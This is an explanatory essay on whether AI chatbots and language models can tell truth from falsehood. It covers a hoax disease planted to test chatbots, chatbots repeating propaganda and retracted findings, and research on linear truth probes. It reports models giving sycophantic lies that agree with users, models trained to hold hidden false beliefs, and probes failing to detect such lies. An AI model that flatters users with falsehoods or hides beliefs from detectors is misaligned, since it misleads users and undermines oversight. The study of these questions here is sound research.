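The team had made the hoax easy for readers to spot. As Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser". His university and its city don't exist. The methods section stated that the whole paper, including its 50 participants, was made up. The team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and listed the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, as one of its funders. The disease's name was also a clue, since doctors use "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eyelid conditions.

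Chatbots described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real within weeks. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats answers that Nature had collected from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called the disease "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, but others came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

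When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first asked about more common problems, such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. This is roughly how a rare diagnosis should rank, but a patient with an unexplained complaint would still have ended up with a diagnosis that no doctor could confirm.

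#### Training or retrieval?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the test with training in mind. She knew developers use Common Crawl, a non-profit's large archive of web pages, and expected at most the blog posts might get through. She was surprised that the preprints did too. She also noted that chatbots now look up information on the live web.

The chatbots' answers from April 2024 more likely came from retrieval than from training. The first blog post about the disease had appeared in mid-March, at most about six weeks earlier, and developers need far longer than that to collect text, pretrain a model and release it. The chatbots probably didn't make up their descriptions either, as AI Overviews did with the saying about the swan. The link to blue light matches the hoax too closely, unless the question had already mentioned blue light.

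By 2025 the answers could have come from either training or web search, because new models could have learned from the posts and papers. Testing the same model with web search switched off would help to separate the two, but the published answers don't include that comparison. It is also unclear whether the models received the statement that the paper was made up. A search system may pass only part of a page to the model, and a title or abstract would have contained fewer of the jokes. If a model did receive the whole paper, it failed to apply a plain statement that the text was false.

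#### From a preprint to a journal

People fell for the hoax as well. In November 2024, the medical journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of dark circles under the eyes in 250 patients at an Indian hospital. In their discussion of screen time, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and added that research on its mechanism was under way. They cited the second fake paper, whose title in their reference list describes a trial "with an r-BS design".

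The invented disease played no part in the study's measurements, but the citation gave bixonimania a mention in a peer-reviewed journal by people with no connection to the hoaxers. Osmanovic Thunström says this made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. A system that counts sources would take the article as independent confirmation, although its only evidence for bixonimania was the fake paper.

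Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The notice is listed under the original authors' names as Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), *Retraction*. It gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and says that the editors no longer trust the accuracy or origin of the work and that the authors disagree with the retraction. The notice doesn't name bixonimania, so a model trained on both documents would have to connect them through the article's title and then infer which disease was fictitious.

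The preprint server has also taken down both papers. After Nature's story appeared, several chatbots began to describe the disease correctly. The false answers attracted attention, and most writing about bixonimania is now about the hoax, so future models will probably learn that the disease is fake.

### Retracted papers

A retraction is meant to warn readers that they can't rely on a paper. But a language model may have been trained on the paper before the journal retracted it. Even if the training text includes the retraction notice, the notice is usually a short, separate document, while other articles, news reports and blog posts may have repeated the paper's claims for years.

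In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 studies, 30 times each. All the studies had attracted a lot of attention online, and all had been retracted or seriously questioned. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the studies received fairly high scores. The researchers then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true. It answered yes, or leaned towards yes, two-thirds of the time.

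Some of these answers may have been right, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism or missing ethical approval, and a claim in such a paper can be true. But at least one claim the model accepted had been known to be false for more than a decade. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so its successors may do better.

Chatbots with web access have a better chance of recognizing a retracted paper, since the journal's page normally displays the retraction, but they don't always use that information. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in three.

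### How current chatbots handle false stories

Experiments with planted text show what can go wrong, but to find out how often it does, researchers have to ask ordinary AI products about false stories already circulating. Two investigations published in 2026 did this and reached rather different conclusions.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, pro-Russian accounts blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic monastery there, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the six chatbots Americans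 use most, all with web access.

The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking if it corrected the user at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its source at some point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these counted as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled.

In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), chatbots failed to challenge a false story in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7%, and nearly another fifth of the answers were muddled. Ordinary search did worse, failing on 18 of 120 pages of results, or 15%. A page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with one accurate link and several false ones would have passed. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if all the answers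 and pages were independent. They may not be, because they concern only 15 stories, and a story that fools one product may well fool others.

The AI summaries above search results also debunked most of the stories, but failed more often than the ordinary links. Google showed summaries for all but three questions, and they were mostly right. Microsoft's Bing showed summaries for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk the story. DuckDuckGo's results fell between the two. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context. The questions NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary.

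A chatbot's answer can mislead even when it includes a warning. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, but it actually came from a video imitating the magazine, which had never reported it. The chatbot warned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a warning is better than nothing but does little good after a long repetition of the falsehood.

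Full Fact reached a gloomier conclusion in the trial described earlier. Its list of 39 major errors contains 33 claims that at least one model got wrong before the fact check came out and six errors that appeared or persisted afterwards. Grok was wrong about 23 of the 33 claims and ChatGPT about nine.

| | NPR and NewsGuard | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 stories spread by or for foreign governments | Claims its reporters were about to debunk |
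| Typical subject | A political or military event | A picture or video |
| Wording | Half neutral, half assuming the claim was true | Neutral |
| When asked | Up to seven months after the story appeared | Just before the fact check, then again after it |
| Products | Six chatbots with web access | Three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5, through developer access |
| Result | 12 complete failures in 180 answers | 39 major errors, with no total number of questions |

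Timing alone could explain much of the difference. Full Fact asked its questions when a claim was new and before it had written its own correction, which is when people most need help. Many of the stories in the other test had been around for months, giving other journalists time to investigate them.

The subjects also differed, as 27 of the 33 claims concerned pictures or videos, such as an Egyptian television scene that ChatGPT took for real footage of an Israeli soldier. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts, not the images. A model that can't open a link has to guess from the words around it. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it tried them later, but the fact checks were online by then.

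The missing total number of claims also matters. If the reporters had used 40 claims, at least one model would have been wrong about more than 80% of them, compared with 11% if they had used 300.

NewsGuard's earlier audits had worse results than its test with NPR. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Gemini's share rose from 7% to 17%, while Claude's didn't change. The overall share rose partly because many chatbots refused to discuss the news in 2024 but answered every question by 2025. For example, a chatbot that refuses half of all questions and gets 30% of the rest wrong makes errors 15% of the time. If it starts answering every question with the same accuracy, its error rate doubles to 30%.

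### Does the Pravda network influence chatbots?

Some propagandists may be publishing text to influence chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish huge amounts of material but have few human readers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard argues that the network aims to influence chatbots' answers by flooding search results and the web crawlers that collect training data. In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, ten chatbots repeated false stories from the network about a third of the time.

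Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. They attribute these references to data voids, which are subjects that hardly any reliable sources cover. If someone asks about an obscure rumour, the only pages that match may be the ones spreading it.

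The two figures are hard to compare because the result depends on which stories the researchers choose and how they ask about them. NewsGuard didn't publish all of its prompts. It says in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it has given researchers newer false stories and prompts on request. Others can use these to look for the same weakness, but not to repeat the original test.

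The explanations also overlap, because a network that publishes on every rumour will fill many of the gaps that other writers leave. But the explanations differ on whether the number of articles matters. In a data void, one article might mislead chatbots as much as a thousand copies would. If volume matters, a thousand copies would also mislead them on subjects that reliable sources cover.

The limited evidence mostly concerns retrieval. In the 2026 test, AI answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. These sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled it, or a shortage of better sources may explain both the failures and the sites' presence. Neither result shows that the network's articles have changed any model's parameters.

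Governments may have more influence on training where they control most of the text in a language. NPR cites a study in Nature in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. They attribute this to control of the media, which leaves models with few dissenting sources in the country's language.

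Accurate text seems to help in the same way. Wack and other researchers examined how models handled false stories that had little reliable coverage. According to Abu-Fadel, the models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other journalists are also more likely to cover, so the fact checks may not account for the whole difference. An exploratory part of the analysis suggests that corrections can also improve a model's later answers by entering its training text.

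## Do models represent whether a statement is true?

A chatbot that repeats a false story may never have learned the truth, or it may have learned the truth in training and still written something false. Its answers alone often can't show which. Since about 2022, researchers have therefore also studied the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a statement. These numbers tend to differ between true and false statements, but researchers disagree about what the difference represents.

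### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. The list for the last token of a statement can hold information about the whole statement, because the model passes information forward from earlier tokens.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

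score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

where h₁, …, hₙ are the activations and w₁, …, wₙ are the weights. Researchers label a set of statements as true or false, record the model's activations for each, and adjust the weights until true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. They call the resulting list of weights a truth direction. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as the weights. The model itself doesn't change. With thousands of weights, a probe can pick up almost any difference between two sets of sentences, so it has to be tested on statements unlike those it learned from.

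In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that needs no labels. It takes pairs of statements, one true and one false, and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simple statements about facts that Llama 2 models had very likely learned, such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. In the larger models, a probe trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

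They also tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. They asked the model to label Spanish translations as true or false, and added to its activations a truth direction learned from statements about cities. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means that the model called false translations true as confidently as it did true ones. In the model with 13 billion parameters, the effect was 0.85. Subtracting the direction to make the model call true translations false had an effect of 0.97.

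A probe might only detect whether a sentence is likely, since true statements about cities are usually also more probable. Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to check this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance where true statements tended to be less probable, so the truth probes must have found something other than probability. Puzzlingly, though, adding the direction for likely text also made the 13-billion-parameter model label false translations as true, with an effect of 0.70.

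### A group of truthful writers

Nobody labels a model's training text as true or false, so it isn't obvious why training would produce a truth direction. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it comes from modelling writers. A news agency and a medical journal cover different subjects, but both are usually accurate, and they may share other features, such as formal prose. A model that groups such writers together can predict that a writer who is right about vaccines will also be right about the weather. Joshi and colleagues use the term "truthful persona" for what these writers have in common.

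If this is correct, a model's activations should contain some information about the kind of writer it is imitating before it begins to answer. Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, an early assistant based on Llama, questions about popular misconceptions from the TruthfulQA collection. They trained probes on the model's activations for the question alone. The best probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 resembles accuracy, but balances missed cases against false alarms.) The probe beat random guessing in five of the six largest categories of question, so it wasn't relying only on the topic. The researchers acknowledge that it may have relied on the question's style or on a false assumption in the question.

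They then finetuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions are about unrelated facts, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't help with a question about climate. They finetuned other versions on untruthful answers, or on ordinary questions from two other collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. The last column shows results on a separate set of misconceptions.

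| Finetuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Neither of the ordinary collections made the model more truthful, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement. Finetuning also helped with categories the researchers had left out, such as health and law, and it worked equally well with a quarter as many examples. This suggests that the model was changing which kind of answer it gave, not learning new facts.

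A simpler explanation is that the model learned to deny things, since "no" is often the right answer to these questions. The separate set of misconceptions was meant to rule out such shortcuts, but truthful finetuning raised the score there by only five points, well within the margin of error of about ten. Untruthful finetuning lowered the score by much more, so the model seems to have learned something general about giving false answers.

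Joshi and colleagues trained small models on invented arithmetic to test whether a group of truthful writers is necessary. Each operation had a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol between 3 and 2 might truly mean addition, giving 5, but some writers would treat it as subtraction and give 1. In one version, two writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operation, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other, each writer was truthful about a different set of operations, so there was no truthful group.

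The researchers trained probes to predict whether the model's next answer would be true, then tested them on operations the probes hadn't seen. The probes did better when the text had a truthful group. In a related experiment, the model had to predict how a writer would use an operation they had never used in the training text. With a truthful group, it predicted the true meaning for a truthful writer. Without one, it predicted the false meaning even for the most truthful writer tested, apparently because the most similar writer in the training text had used the false meaning.

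Further probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever kind of writer it was imitating. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one. If larger models do the same, finetuning could make them more truthful by changing only which answer they select. However, real text is harder to learn from because, unlike the equations in this experiment, it doesn't begin with a token naming the writer.

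### Falsehoods that occur together

In the second explanation, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models can learn to represent truth just because false statements occur near other false statements, even if truthful writers don't share a style. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second one better.

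They looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Of the events with a definite label, 2.09% were marked as not having happened. If these were spread at random, two events from the same article would both have this label with probability 0.0209² = 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. This is only indirect evidence for the theory, which depends on false statements clustering, because the labels don't identify lies or mistakes. For example, an accurate report that a strike was called off also contains an event that didn't happen.

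Ravfogel and colleagues then built a toy world to study what such clustering would do. Each text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. The tokens might stand for "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". With probability p, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are chosen at random.

Suppose p is 0.8, there are 512 possible attributes, and a model has memorised all the correct ones. If it ignores the first pair, its best prediction for the last token gives the correct attribute a probability of about 0.8 and spreads the rest over the others. If it checks whether the first pair is true, it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 after a true pair and give all 512 attributes equal probability after a false one. The table shows the loss on the last token in bits.

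| Kind of text | Share of texts | Loss if the model ignores the first pair | Loss if it checks the first pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80% | 0.32 | 0 |
| False | 20% | 11.32 | 9 |
| Average | | 2.52 | 1.80 |

Checking the first pair saves 0.72 bits. When there are many possible attributes, the saving is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is the amount of information in knowing whether a text is true or false. The saving is largest, at one bit, when half the texts are false. If only 1% are false, it falls to 0.08 bits. Training can therefore reward a model for keeping track of truth even though the loss never refers to it.

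The researchers also worked out how their simplest model did this. It learns to represent a subject and its correct attribute so that they largely cancel when it adds them together. A true pair therefore leaves smaller activations overall than a false pair does. Normalisation then rescales the activations to the same overall size in every case. This magnifies what remains after a true pair, including the prediction for the second subject, so the model becomes more confident. After a false pair, the prediction stays weak. The rescaling also lets a linear probe separate true texts from false ones, which it couldn't do before.

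When the model also learned its own representations and 1% of the texts were false, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps. At that stage it predicted them even after a false pair. A probe could separate true from false texts only after about 7,500 steps, roughly when the model became less confident after false pairs. Small models trained on real facts, paired so that both were true or both were false, went through the same two phases.

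Pretrained models behave partly as the theory predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to complete statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the model's activations made the correct answer more likely, even after false statements.

They also examined saved versions of a Pythia model from different stages of training. The probe predicted whether the preceding statements were true. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means it ranks every false example above every true one.

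| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap in Pythia, since the probe improved while the model was still learning facts. This may be because pretraining keeps introducing new facts, whereas the toy world had a small fixed set. The researchers found no sign that normalisation creates the truth direction there, so even if the theory correctly explains why models track truth, larger models probably do it through a different mechanism.

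### Probes and the word "not"

A probe can do well on ordinary statements without detecting anything like truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* by adding "not" to statements. They rebuilt an earlier set of probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear probes, on a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. They trained the probes on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, then tested them on scientific facts.

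| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so the probes did worse than guessing. For the last column, the researchers also trained the probes on the original scientific facts and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes had seen both the facts and the word "not", but still did only slightly better than chance.

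One possible explanation is that the probes had learned how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Earth" and "sun" are as closely associated in "The Earth doesn't orbit the sun" as in the true version. But a probe that ignored "not" would have got about 18% of the negated statements right, so association can't be the whole explanation. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude more generally that probes learn features that happen to correlate with truth in their training examples. More varied examples would break some of these correlations, but others might remain.

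In *Truth is universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied that the failure comes from how researchers train probes. They found two directions in a model's activations. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, while the other also separates them but swaps true and false when the statements are negated. A probe trained only on statements without negation mixes the two directions, but training on both kinds of statement separates them. Their classifier told simple true and false statements apart with 94% accuracy.

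Later work suggests that the result depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes got nearly every negated statement backwards, with scores close to 0. By the middle layers, they handled negation well. The model apparently represents which words go together before it takes "not" into account. Bürger and his coauthors had looked at layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong.

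This doesn't explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann took their activations from the last few layers. Their older model may have represented negation less clearly, or their more flexible probes may have picked up more accidental features of the training examples.

### Different tasks and wording

Poulis and colleagues found that, even in the later layers, a probe could fail when a statement took more steps to check. Probes trained on simple facts about cities also worked on statements that combined two such facts, but they did much worse on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on counting claims about two cities scored 0.57 on claims about five, while a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. So the model's activations did contain the information, but in a different direction from the one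 the first probe had learned.

The truth direction also depended on wording. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the direction almost perpendicular to the original one in the early and middle layers. Different versions of this question produced similar directions. Adding the question sometimes helped probes transfer, for example from arithmetic to facts about cities. These experiments used models with at most nine billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent.

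A model may have a general truth direction even if a probe fails to transfer between kinds of statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement finds a mixture of them. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

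The same probes failed on sycophantic lies (scores around 0.55), in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made a true statement the unexpected one. But a single probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, which shows that a general direction exists.

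The model may not use the general direction. When Ying and colleagues adjusted a smaller Llama model's activations along most of the specialised directions, the model became slightly better at preferring right answers to wrong ones, but adjusting them along the general direction made it slightly worse. The researchers suggest that a probe may create a general direction by combining specialised ones, in which case that direction would help to detect falsehoods but not to prevent them.

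Post-training also affects the result. A probe trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with a score of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the assistant version. Training a model to please users may therefore make it represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

### Conversations and roles

A truth direction can reverse within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations for right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two examples of wrong answers, the probe scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

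The probe had evidently learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained another probe on both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, so that it would have to ignore the instruction. This probe's output still reversed for claims about chakras, rating false ones as factual, after a conversation in which the model had described the spiritual power of chakras and called itself a god. The probe was still mostly right on general science questions.

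Replaying a conversation written by another system had a similar effect. When two models in the text argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's results switched back and forth with the speaker. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely affected the results. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing, and doubt that its knowledge changes. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. The method Burns and colleagues proposed was no more robust, and after a long conversation it sometimes failed even on general questions.

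Role-play doesn't always have such a large effect. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared falsehoods people believed at the time, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, with falsehoods on similar topics that those people would have rejected. A probe that tracked only present-day truth should give both kinds similar scores.

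The probe's scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Finetuning the model to play a character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more intensive method, which also trained the model on the character's values and descriptions of itself, raised it by 0.12. The largest increase, 0.28, came from a separate experiment on emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. That figure is for false claims that deny or defend historical atrocities, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

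| Finetuning | Rise in probe score | Claims the model defended when challenged | Answers that relied on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| To play a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| To adopt a character more deeply | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| On harmful examples | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe's score matches the model's behaviour only roughly. The more intensive character training made the model defend false claims at least as often as the harmful examples did, but changed the probe's score much less.

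Beliefs of the period also kept higher scores during role-play than falsehoods the character would have rejected, so it did have some effect. Even before finetuning, the period's false beliefs scored about 0.38, well above the average false statement. This could be because the training text contains many old books and histories that state these beliefs, or because the probe was trained on simple statements and gave less extreme scores to difficult ones.

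Lampinen and colleagues may have seen a larger effect because they tested the same claims that their conversations had discussed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested many beliefs that the prompt did not mention.

### What else might a probe detect?

Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their results can't show whether models represent truth or what people commonly believe. Telling the two apart requires testing models on statements where the truth differs from common belief.

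| What the probe might detect | A statement that would test it | Expected result if so |
|---|---|---|
| Likely wording | "The city of Paris is not in France" | True |
| Common belief | "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck" | True |
| A reliable-sounding source | A false claim in the style of an encyclopedia | True |
| The expected answer | A wrong answer on opposite day | True |
| What the model has learned | A false claim from thousands of consistent documents | True |

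Negated statements largely rule out the possibility that a probe is detecting likely wording, at least if the probe handles "not" correctly. It is harder to rule out that the probe is detecting the answer the model is expected to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if a probe is trained only on situations in which the model is supposed to be truthful, the right answer and the expected answer are always the same, so the training examples can't separate them. It recommends including examples in which the model is supposed to deceive. It also recommends using the same probe when comparing situations, because a new probe might find a different direction, which researchers could mistake for a change in the model. In the study's experiments, probes trained only on truthful situations still detected the right answer in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones.

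A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect the answer that the model would usually give. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie, and tests whether probes can still detect that belief when the model plays someone who disagrees. The researchers discard questions that the assistant gets wrong, which makes sense for studying lie detection. But the default answer is then always true, so the test can't show which of the two a probe detects.

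Separating the two requires a model that has learned something false. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, then checked that the beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and affected other tasks. Two kinds of activation probe detected prompted lies better in more capable models, but did much worse on the 13 trained models. A method based on the written reasoning remained 82% accurate, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

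The false claims that researchers implanted for *Believe It or Not*, such as the wrong baking temperature, provide a more direct test. Truth probes trained on general knowledge rated most of these claims as closer to true statements than to false ones. Since the claims were false, the probes must have responded to something the model had learned from the documents. The researchers then searched for a single direction that would classify the implanted claims as false and true statements as true. They found one that worked for all but the most plausible claims. But they had to label the implanted claims as false to find it, so it doesn't show that the model treated them as false. The direction may have picked up some other trace of the finetuning.

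The same confusion would arise in the toy world of Ravfogel and colleagues, where a "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject. If most texts paired a subject with the same wrong attribute, the model would memorise it, and the correct attribute would look false. The truthful-writer account implies something similar for any misconception that reliable writers share.

A finetuned Llama 2 favoured invented facts about people when they came from texts written like newspapers, so a truth probe might also respond to signs of a careful writer. Researchers could check this by writing the same true and false claims in both formal and careless prose. If the probe detected only style, its score would depend on the prose and not on whether the claim was true.

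*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe with only two categories must classify every statement as true or false, even one about a person who never appeared in the training text or one that people disagree about. A high score for such a statement may reflect the researchers' choice of labels more than anything in the model. A third category for statements the model can't judge would at least separate them from false ones.

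Truth is hardest to separate from what most of the training text says. Krestnikov's small models could help, because they learned from equal numbers of right solutions and consistently wrong ones. Researchers could train a probe on other mathematics problems, then use it to score both kinds of solution. A probe that detected truth should score the right solutions higher, while one that detected agreement with the training text should score both about the same. The models gave the two kinds of solution almost equal probability, so similar scores seem more likely.

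## What can "true" mean for a model trained on what people say?

A researcher who wants to train a truth probe must first label some statements as true, and so has to decide what "true" means. The decision hardly matters for "Paris is in France", because geographers and ordinary writers agree on it and maps show it. It matters much more for popular misconceptions, fiction, words that change their meaning, and discoveries that nobody has written about yet.

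### Four working definitions

Joshi and colleagues count a text as truthful if it is consistent with facts "that most domain experts agree upon". Ravfogel and colleagues use a toy world without experts, in which a subject's true attribute is the one that frequently appears with it in the training text. They describe what real models encode similarly, as consistency with the majority of the training examples. Krestnikov uses truth to mean correct derivation in mathematics and factual accuracy in Wikipedia paragraphs, and adds that "models compress text, not reality".

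Krasheninnikov and colleagues define what it means for a model to internalise a statement, or treat it as true. A model has internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to the extent that it would direct someone looking for the tower to Rome instead of Paris. The definition concerns only the model's behaviour, so a model can internalise a falsehood as thoroughly as a fact.

The table applies the definitions based on experts, frequency and derivation to some awkward statements.

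| Statement | Do most experts agree? | Is it the most common answer in the text? | Does it follow by correct steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a mirror brings bad luck, in text that mostly repeats the superstition | No | Yes | No |
| Continents don't move, in text from before 1931 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The right product of two numbers, in text that mostly follows a false rule | Yes | No | Yes |
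| A new theorem with a correct proof that nobody has read | Not yet | No | Yes |

The German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, but most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. If we labelled statements according to the expert opinion of 1930, we would train a probe to classify his theory as false.

The choice of definition also limits what an experiment can show. If truth is defined as the most frequent answer, a model that repeats a widespread misconception has learned the truth, and no experiment could show that its answer is wrong.

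### Four theories of truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) surveys philosophers' main accounts of what truth is.

On the correspondence theory, a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. The belief that Samuel Ramey sings is true because it corresponds to the fact that he sings. A model's output is then true or false regardless of how the model produced it, just as a random guess at a stranger's birthday is true if the date is right. But the words must refer to something in the world, and some philosophers doubt that a model's words do. A standing objection to the theory is that nobody has fully explained what correspondence is.

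The coherence theory holds that a belief is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. This would suit a model trained only on text, since such a model can check only whether sentences fit together. But the invented documents about baking cakes at 450°F also fit together. A coherence theorist can reply that they conflict with everything else people have written about ovens and cakes. That reply works well for claims with many consequences, but not for a birthday, because almost any date is consistent with the rest of what people know. According to the encyclopedia, the theory is also hard to hold without believing that the world is in some sense made of beliefs. Many people therefore accept coherence as a test of truth but not as what truth is.

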